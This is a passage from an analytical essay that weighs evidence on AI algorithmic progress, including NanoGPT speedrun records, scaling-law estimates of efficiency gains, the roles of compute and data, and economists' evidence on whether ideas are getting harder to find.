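Each record started from the one before it, so the steps would multiply to the total however they interacted. This therefore doesn't prove that improvements multiply. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the same design to explain how its developers improved a large model, changing the data first, then the architecture and then the training settings. Such a sequence gives the correct total, but the credit each change gets depends on the order. In the invented complementary pair, whichever component comes first gets credit for 1.1× and the second for 1.82×. In the redundant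 pair, the first gets 1.8× and the second 1.11×.

We learn more from the speedrun when someone measures the same improvement at two stages. Muon, an optimiser invented during the contest, evens out the size of an update across directions. It first cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26× speedup, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). Rupesh Srivastava later rebuilt the contest's code around a more modern transformer. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (2025), this model trained in 10 minutes 15 seconds with AdamW and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a 1.68× speedup.

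Muon's larger speedup in the later system is little evidence that it complements a modern transformer, because Muon itself had improved in the meantime. One record refined it, cutting the time from 24.9 to 22.3 minutes, and another spread its calculations across the chips, cutting the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. Multiplying these two gains by the original 1.26× gives 1.63×, close to Srivastava's figure. His two models also differed in some details besides the optimiser.

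Redundancy is easier to find in the later records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by one of the contributors, describes a record set by removing part of the model's first layer. A test had shown that this part contributed less than the corresponding parts of other layers. Without it, the model needed more training steps, but each step was faster, and the change saved about 1.5 seconds overall.

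Improvement in the record time also slowed. The time fell from 45 minutes to about 3 minutes by January 2025, a 15-fold improvement in about eight months. It roughly halved over the next 14 months. If complementarity had been the strongest influence, later improvements should have brought larger proportional gains, because they had more parts to work with. But *Aster* (2026) reports that three records set with AI systems each improved the time by only 0.9% to 1.6%.

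This slowdown is weak evidence against reinforcement, because the contest began with an outdated model. Contributors had a large stock of existing research to use at the start and much less later on. METR found that most of the first 20 records applied or adapted known techniques. Over the whole period, imported ideas produced a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ideas a 3.0-fold gain and ideas invented in the contest a 1.6-fold gain. The evidence is also weak because nobody recorded how much work went into each improvement.

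The contest also has a version that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

The agents were good at combining methods but rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove components one at a time and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been slowing training. Claude's final version left out Soft-Muon and NorMuon-lite, which Codex's kept. The two versions also differed in other ways, but their similar results suggest that these methods added little beyond what the rest of the system already did.

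## How much of past algorithmic progress depended on other advances?

The NanoGPT contest fixes the target and uses a small model, so its records can't show whether an improvement helps more in a larger one. To measure progress across the field, researchers compare models from different years. Those models differ in their methods and in how much compute their developers used, and the effects of the two are hard to separate because some methods help more with more compute.

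### Separating methods from compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known attempt. They gathered about 230 usable models from 2012 to 2023, each with a score for predicting standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

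N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The paper represents better methods by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a model from 2020 is treated as a larger model from 2015 trained on more data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of "effective compute", the amount of compute that the older methods would have needed to reach the same loss.

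In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula, better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published version of the paper gives a wider range of about 2 to 22 months, at 90% confidence. Extending the trend, Ho and colleagues calculated that better methods multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Later work often applies this figure to 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset, but doubling every 8 months for 11 years would multiply effective compute by about 93,000.

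Nobody has observed a gain of that size. Ho and colleagues note that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold difference, and they warn that some innovations may work only at certain scales. They also estimate that compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more than better methods did.

Their main formula assumes that methods improve steadily with time and help small and large models equally. Versions in which α and β changed over the years predicted the data about as well, so the historical record is also compatible with improvements that depend on scale. Ho and colleagues made a similar assumption about capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and left the alternative for future work.

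### Labs with better methods

The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this could distort the result. Developers choose their budgets after seeing how well their methods work. If the labs with the best methods also collect the most data, anyone who fits the formula will attribute some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. If those labs instead use less data because they are already ahead, the estimate will be too high.

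Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods tended to coincide with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

The real correlation is unknown, but the historical fit gave a worryingly low value of about 0.04 for β, which describes how quickly extra data reduces loss. Controlled experiments gave around 0.37. Calculating the rate of progress in using data involves dividing by β, so a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the same error applied to the whole trend, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, since the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways.

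Anson Ho, one of the original paper's lead authors, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho still guesses that better software, including data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the separate effects of compute, release date and developer across 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and a single company could release two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold. Progress shared by the whole field raised effective compute 7.5-fold, while the compute behind the best-performing model rose almost 5,000-fold over the same period.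 Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

Better methods made more difference to small models. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) likewise estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. So catching up can take much less compute each year even while the best models get most of their gains from using more of it.

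Part of this saving depends on compute used to train other models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so an estimate of algorithmic progress can include the benefit of that earlier, bigger training run.

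### An advantage that grows with compute

Experiments can avoid the problem of selection, because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets. Besides testing components one at a time, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of network at many sizes on the same web text. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and the two kinds of transformer had 1.6 to 29 million. For each kind they fitted a curve relating loss to compute, C:

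loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss. A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute increases.

| Network | α | A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro transformer (close to the 2017 design) | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

Because the exponents differ, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM changes with scale. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. If the fitted curves continue to hold, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

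The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the later design changes as constant. But if the small difference between the exponents is real and holds at larger scales, the modern design's advantage would roughly double between the smallest of these experiments and a typical large model of 2023.

The other scale-dependent change they identify is a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size, so a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model with 29 times the parameters on 3.5 times the data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this example. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after their model.

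Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that switching from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule makes training about 1.2 times as efficient at 10^20 arithmetic operations, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 times at 10^24. The gain increases because Kaplan's rule wastes a larger share of compute as budgets grow. These figures assume that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

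Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it cost little before training runs became huge. Finding it also took a series of expensive runs. If so, growth in compute made the correction more valuable and helped researchers discover it. The second effect is a kind of spillover into research, but it came from bigger budgets, not from work on another subproblem.

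### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as the compute level for notable models in 2023, and combined the gains. The last column uses logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
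| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. The remaining 2.6× includes an estimated 2× from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. It also includes the measured gain from the modern components, which was smaller when they were combined than separate tests had suggested.

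The total corresponds to 2.1-fold progress a year since 2012, compared with 2.8-fold in Ho and colleagues' estimate. The gain was much smaller at small compute budgets. With 10^16 operations, it may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

These totals are extrapolated from LSTM runs of at most about 10^17 operations to a 2023 budget roughly 100,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they held the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they let that loss change too. The two big changes make up most of the gain across these ranges, so that finding is better supported than the size of the total.

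The measured gap could also be wrong for reasons this test doesn't cover. Engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but there is very little research on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might improve their performance. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may have a bigger advantage on longer ones.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider it conclusive that past progress mostly favoured large scales. That seems too strong for experiments this small, but the direction is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study of speech models that also found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs.

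### Progress compared with what?

Byrnes illustrates the effect with a hypothetical field that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and never improves its methods again. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 budgets as at 2018 budgets, measuring progress against the LSTM will show a further tenfold gain over those seven years. That is about 39% a year, even though the methods stayed the same.

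Gundlach and colleagues find the same thing in their extrapolation, which uses a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows about fourfold a year. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers of the same modern design stays at 2×. Both figures are correct, but a laboratory that already uses transformers can't gain more by switching to them. A forecaster who extends the first trend may be counting on improvements that the laboratory already has.

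This also complicates the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson about whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones. The move to transformers was a large step, but its value grew over time. The advantage over LSTMs was about 77× at 2017 compute budgets, and in the extrapolation it exceeds 1,000× by 2023, with data and model size in balance. One idea combined with steadily growing compute can therefore look like a long series of small discoveries on a chart.

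It may also explain why Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a gain of only 7.2×, about a fifth of the total gain on a log scale. Their formula left little room for the transformer's advantage to grow with scale, so the later growth would have appeared as general progress over time.

### When compute stops growing

The constant 2× for mixture-of-experts models may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites one study that estimates a 7× gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates 20× at 10^20. Although their estimates differ, both studies find that the gain increases with compute. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total to about 11,800×, and scale-dependent changes would make up 97% of it on the logarithmic scale.

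Companies with limited compute also benefit from such methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek's most important innovations, including a mixture-of-experts design, work best at scale. DeepSeek's compute savings would have been smaller on a tiny model.

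People disagree about what this implies for AI systems that improve their own software while the supply of chips stays fixed, and Tillman sees an argument on each side. One is that past progress would have been much slower without growing compute. With compute held at 10^18 operations, the gain from 2017 to 2025 falls from 21,400× to 155×, a doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. If the future resembles the past, software alone should improve more slowly than the usual trend suggests. The 21,400× and 155× figures come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper and cover different years, so they aren't comparable with 3,360×.

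The opposing argument is that the future may not resemble the past, because each increase in compute may bring new useful methods within reach. Nobody knows how many such methods there are at compute budgets that developers haven't tried, and AI researchers with a very large but fixed supply of chips might find many. A method with a larger advantage is also easier to notice, because even a crude version will beat a carefully tuned older method.

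Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how much a lack of compute could limit software progress. Economists usually take capability to be A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose instead that capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 1,000 as well increases capability to 1,000,000.

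However, they add that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because companies were paying for scale. If so, the historical pattern reflects where researchers searched more than what they could have found. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as some university groups already do.

### The part played by data

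Gundlach and colleagues measured how well each network predicted the same kind of text, so their experiments leave out gains from better training data. Ho and colleagues' estimate includes those gains but can't separate them from gains from better use of data.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the improvement. Llama 2 (2023) was trained largely on ordinary web pages, while the newer Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that its developers chose to raise its benchmark scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 is still better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. The amount of progress attributed to data therefore depends on which skills people measure.

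Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took seven published model recipes and seven public datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

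Patel and Han conclude that improvements to the recipe and to the data are mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and data, a formula that added an effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores. But they trained only one model per combination, and even if the effects add up on a benchmark's scale, the savings in compute may not multiply.

Their own figures suggest that the savings from data and recipes don't multiply. If they did, the 2025 recipe and data together would be about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Data and recipes therefore seem to interact. As with the components of a transformer, the shortfall could reflect either redundancy or complementarity.

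The balance may differ at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully filtered data, while a large model may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Tillman mentions a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. Patel and Han also point out that much work on model design aims to keep very large training runs from failing. A company might be unable to train its next model without a change that prevents such a failure, even if that change saves no compute in a small experiment.

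Karpathy matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from software tuned to the chips and 8× from better data. These factors are guesses, but the example shows that a large fall in cost doesn't require a large advance in algorithms.

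### Inputs that reinforce each other

Algorithms and compute are the clearest case of reinforcement in this research. The transformer and a large supply of compute each make the other more useful to a developer. But algorithms and compute are inputs to building a model, not subproblems like memory and planning. If anything, the transformer's dominance suggests that progress on different skills had a common cause, since developers use it for nearly every skill a language model has. None of these decompositions measures whether progress on one cognitive ability made another easier to improve.

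Complementarity between algorithms and compute also does not make progress accelerate by itself. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, compute grows 4.1-fold a year and the advantage over LSTMs grows 1.63-fold, so effective compute grows about 6.7-fold. That rate is constant, so the result is still a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If growth in compute slowed to twofold a year, effective compute would grow only about 2.5-fold, because the advantage over LSTMs would also grow more slowly.

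## Are ideas getting harder to find, in the economy and in AI research?

Trends in algorithmic progress show how fast methods improved, but not how much research the improvements took. If a steady percentage trend needs more researchers every year, each researcher contributes less to it. In that case, any help subproblems give one another has been too weak to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which is what premise 3 requires. Economists have looked for this pattern in many technologies besides AI.

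### More researchers for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average wage of college-educated workers, so that rising pay isn't counted as rising effort. A laboratory that spends $100 million when such workers earn $100,000 counts as 1,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money goes on equipment.

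Bloom and colleagues' most famous example is the density of computer chips, which doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or roughly 35% growth a year. They added up the research of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and found that effort had risen 18-fold. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

The size of the fall depends on which research they count. It is 8-fold if they include only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, and 26-fold under their broadest definition. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, and the blog Nintil asks whether some companies have become worse at finding ideas. But Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research, so its effort grew from almost nothing. For this reason, as Erdil and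 colleagues point out, narrow measures of effort in a new field often grow much faster than broad ones. The industry-wide figure is a better guide to how much harder it became to improve chips.

Crops show a similar pattern. Average US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. According to Bloom and colleagues, research effort to improve corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell 52-fold. When research on crop protection is included, effort rose 5-fold and productivity fell 12-fold. Cotton was an exception by this broader measure, as effort rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity improved by 1.3% a year.

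For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures years of life saved and uses the number of publications as a stand-in for research effort. In 1985, each publication of a clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one. However, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. The decline for cancer as a whole was also small, at 0.6% a year, when all publications were counted instead of just clinical trials.

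They also studied companies listed on the stock market. Among the 469 they could follow for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold while sales growth per effective researcher fell 9.2-fold, and only 12% of the companies became more productive at research. Sales growth can slow for many reasons unrelated to research, and the main sample left out decades in which a company's sales shrank. When they relaxed that rule, the measure still fell 6- to 8-fold.

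### Harder to find, yet faster every year

"Harder to find" refers here to percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues summarise how quickly it gets harder with a number, β:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of the technology, S is the number of effective researchers, and α is a constant. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at a steady percentage rate. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate they can achieve.

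Multiplying both sides by A gives the idea production function from earlier, with φ = 1 − β and λ = 1. With constant effort, the technology eventually grows as t^(1/β). The table uses β values from the main results of Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper.

| Technology or measure | β | φ | Long-run growth with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 0.8 | t^5 |
| Companies' market value | 0.9 | 0.1 | t^1.1 |
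| Companies' sales | 1.1 | −0.1 | t^0.9 |
| Cotton yield, seed research only | 2.5 | −1.5 | t^0.4 |
| US economy | 3.4 | −2.4 | t^0.3 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 7.2 | −6.2 | t^0.1 |

When β is between 0 and 1, ideas get harder to find in this sense, but constant effort still produces superlinear growth. In chips, the clearest case, if β is 0.2 and effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014, instead of the actual increase of roughly 3 million-fold. Growth would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year, but each year would still have added more transistors than the year before.

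Chip researchers' productivity rose between 1971 and 2014 if we count the transistors they added per chip instead of the percentage improvement. A 35% improvement in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors per chip as a 35% improvement in 1971. The industry needed 18 times as many researchers to achieve it, so each one added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but chips still have the lowest positive β in the study because research effort grew so quickly. Chip density rose by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, which gives a β of 0.2 (7/35). In the whole economy, technology improved by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research because so many industries wanted better chips.

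The estimates are too rough to treat as laws of nature. With crop protection included, cotton has a β of −0.9, which would mean that a constant number of researchers could make yields grow ever faster, without limit. More likely, research effort barely grew, so other influences on yields had a large effect on the estimate.

### Depletion or crowding

The table also assumes that λ is 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, the same data give a β of 0.1 for chips and 1.7 for the economy, so φ rises to 0.9 for chips and −0.7 for the economy. The returns to research, r, don't change. With either value of λ, chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, while the economy's technology doubled about 0.3 times.

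This matters if effort stops growing, because crowding would then stop getting worse, while easy ideas would still become scarcer with every discovery. With λ at 0.5 and constant effort, the economy's technology would grow as t^0.6 instead of t^0.3.

Bloom and colleagues defend their choice partly by arguing that wages already adjust for talent. If companies hire weaker researchers as they expand, they should pay them less, so effort as measured by spending should rise more slowly than headcount. But lower pay doesn't correct for two good researchers trying the same thing. Erdil and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, and another that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Much of the fall in productivity may therefore come from crowding.

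Drug research may be an example of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) report in their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that drug companies' research effort rose about 9-fold after 1970, with little trend in the number of new drugs approved. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but it then partly recovered, and by 2014 the overall fall was 5-fold. They mention another study's suggestion that companies increasingly try approaches that have already failed at other companies. Sharing failed results might reduce that repetition, but it wouldn't help if productivity fell because the easy discoveries had already been made.

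### Have economists measured the right thing?

Official statistics surely miss some of the benefit of new ideas, but the error would have to be enormous to explain the measured fall in research productivity. Research effort in the United States has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the growth rate would have had to rise 23-fold too, from 2% a year in the 1930s to 46%. Missing an extra percentage point of growth every year would be far too small an error to account for the difference.

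Another objection is that percentage growth is the wrong measure because progress was always linear. If a crop's yield rises by two bushels an acre every year, its percentage growth rate falls even if nothing has become harder. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) attribute a similar view to the economist Thomas Philippon in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*.

This explains some of the results, but usually not most of them. Corn's research productivity fell 52-fold. Slower percentage growth accounts for a factor of 2.3, and the rise in research effort accounts for the other factor of 23, which would remain if we counted bushels. The studies of medicine and new drugs already count years of life and approvals instead of percentages, and most of them still find a large fall. For chips, counting in equal steps reverses the conclusion, but chip density clearly didn't grow linearly.

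Critics have also worried that the results come from looking at the economy too broadly or too narrowly. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, research on each product might be as productive as ever even though the national average falls, so Bloom and colleagues studied individual products and companies. But research might get harder on every existing product while new ones keep progress going, as when electric power followed steam. The national figures should include those gains, yet they show a 41-fold fall in research productivity since the 1930s.

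The choice of products remains a weakness. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they couldn't work out which research to count, because generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. They left out several other technologies for the same reason. The method works best where one field's research leads to one measurable result, so it tends to exclude technologies that draw on many kinds of research, where advances in one field might help the others most.

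An essay from the OECD reviews this debate and finds considerable agreement that steady percentage improvement has usually required growing research effort. Most of the disagreement is about why, and about whether steady percentage improvement is the right thing to expect.

### Patents per dollar

Fort and colleagues present the strongest recent challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They separate the production of ideas from the effect of ideas on growth. They matched US patents to companies, including the many small and private ones that earlier studies missed, and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell among publicly traded companies, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents.

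Increases in companies' research spending also came with larger increases in patents than before. In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its research spending typically received about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, it received about 39% more. These figures come from comparing each company with itself over time, but they don't prove that the spending caused the patents.

Patents vary greatly in value, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other companies, as well as "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. Both rose relative to research spending. The link between growth in a company's patents and growth in its sales per worker did not weaken. They conclude that other influences, such as changes in markets or regulation, have slowed growth.

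Patents are still an imperfect measure of ideas. Companies keep many inventions secret, and the most valuable ideas might be the ones that have become scarcer. Fort and colleagues also adjusted research spending for consumer prices, whereas Bloom and colleagues adjusted it for wages. When researchers' pay outpaces inflation, spending adjusted for prices grows faster than spending adjusted for wages. Adjusting for prices should therefore lower measured patents per dollar, so it can't explain why they rose.

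Even so, the results conflict less than the titles suggest. Suppose 100 researchers add 100 patents in a year to a stock of 1,000. Later, 200 researchers add 400 patents in a year to a stock of 10,000. Each researcher now produces two patents instead of one, but the stock grows by 4% instead of 10%, so percentage growth per researcher has fallen 5-fold, from 0.1% to 0.02%.

In this example, φ is about 0.3. Patents per researcher rise whenever φ is above 0, and percentage growth per researcher falls whenever φ is below 1, so both happen when φ is between 0 and 1. Fort and colleagues' results are good evidence against the very negative values of φ in the table if patents are a fair measure of ideas, but they aren't evidence that φ has reached 1.

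### How fast does AI software improve?

Researchers estimate r for AI by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. The efficiency estimates that Forethought collected from several areas for its 2025 analysis of automated AI research vary widely.

| Area | Measure | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | compute for training | 16 months |
| Image recognition | compute for running the model | 15 months |
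| Translation | compute for training | 4 to 6 months |
| Go | compute for training | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game | compute for training | 25 days |
| Atari games | amount of data needed | 10 to 18 months |
| Language models | compute for training | about 8 months |
| Language models | price of using a given capability | about 4 months |

Forethought gives most weight to language models and settles on about six months. It considers eight months too slow because that figure leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompts, and four months too fast because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept lower profits.

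Progress on older computer algorithms has been less encouraging. Forethought cites a survey that measured how quickly many kinds of algorithm handle very large datasets. Nearly half had barely improved in decades, about a quarter had typically doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled in less than a year. The AI results may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to track, since people are more likely to measure progress on tasks like Go or translation when there has been some.

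If software efficiency doubles every six months, r is above 1 as long as research effort doubles less than twice a year. Forethought concluded that r is probably above 1 using the number of human researchers as its measure of effort. The next table shows how much r depends on the estimates of efficiency doubling time and research effort growth. It includes a doubling time of 14 months because that is roughly the slow end of the range Ho and colleagues gave for language models.

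| Software efficiency doubles every | r if effort doubles every 2 years | r if effort doubles every year | r if effort doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 months | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 14 months | 1.7 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

With these ranges, r could be well above or well below 1. The uncertainty is larger if labs with better methods also chose different amounts of data, as Whitfill argued. Forethought adds that efficiency doesn't capture some of the most valuable advances, such as the training that turned a text predictor into a useful assistant. Counting those would raise r, but nobody has a good way to measure them.

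A high r leads to acceleration only if better software increases research effort, as it would if AI systems did the research. With a constant number of human researchers, progress depends on φ alone.

### A poor fit between effort and progress

Dividing one growth rate by another assumes that effort caused the progress, and Erdil and colleagues recommend testing this assumption. If a measure of effort is useful, changes in it should help explain when progress sped up. They often found that no available measure significantly improved the fit, so the data couldn't rule out a λ of 0.

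The λ of 0 probably reflects short, noisy data in which effort rose too smoothly to reveal its effect. Taken literally, it would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing, which is hard to believe. If the data can't show how much effort matters, they also can't give a reliable estimate of φ, which measures how much past ideas help. Steady exponential progress would require φ to equal 1 if effort made no difference, and a much lower φ if effort made a large difference.

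It can also be unclear whose research effort to count, as with the chess program Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues tracked its efficiency from 2013 to 2024 and found a conspicuous jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A researcher who counted only the people working on Stockfish would credit them with an unusually productive year, although much of the work behind neural networks happened elsewhere. Counting everyone who works on game-playing programs would give a different growth rate for effort, and so a different r for the same program.

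AI as a whole has the same difficulty. Effort could mean the staff of a few leading companies, everyone who publishes on machine learning, or the money spent on both. The staff of the leading companies may grow faster than the wider field because those companies were recently small. A forecaster who uses that faster growth will get a lower r, which would partly reflect people moving to those companies rather than research getting harder.

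### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If a company doubles both its staff and its computing power, counting only the researchers understates how much its inputs grew and makes the estimate of r too high.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated an idea production function that includes both. In the notation used earlier, it is:

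dA/dt = B × K^κ × L^λ × A^φ

K is research equipment (mostly computing power in AI), L is the number of researchers, and B is a constant. The exponent κ measures how much output rises when researchers get more equipment. The data cover 151 deep learning models from 2012 to 2021 on two computer vision tasks, and include estimates of each team's skill based on its members' publications.

One study found that deep learning research relies much more on equipment than ordinary research does. In a competitive market, a company's deep learning research would be about five times as equipment-intensive as US academic science and engineering, where equipment accounts for roughly 6% of research spending.

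That could speed up progress because equipment can grow much faster than the workforce. New ideas raise output, some of the extra output pays for more equipment, and the equipment helps researchers find more ideas. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, as in an illustration by Besiroglu and colleagues. If equipment's share of research spending rises from 6% to 30%, technology's long-run growth rate rises from about 0.9 to about 1.7 times the workforce's growth rate. Besiroglu and colleagues themselves estimate that widespread use of deep learning in research could raise US productivity growth to between 1.7 and 2 times its average over the past 70 years.

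This is a large extrapolation from two image tasks to all of science. The data also record the compute that each published model used, so the result may partly reflect that larger models perform better, rather than how much compute helps researchers discover new methods. The faster growth comes from investment, so it would occur even if research on one subproblem never helped another.

Compute also changes how to read the earlier table. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in milestone AI models doubled about every six months in the deep learning era. If compute for experiments grew as fast and were the only input that mattered, the last column would apply. In that case, r would be about 1 if software efficiency also doubled every six months. The true value of r presumably lies between the estimates for people and for compute, but determining where requires knowing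 κ and λ.

For example, suppose κ and λ are both 0.5, φ is 0.25, and a field doubles its researchers and its compute every year. Its technology will eventually double 1.33 times a year, so r appears to be 1.33. Now suppose AI systems take over the research but the supply of compute stays fixed. Only λ counts towards the feedback, so the relevant r is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, and progress slows.

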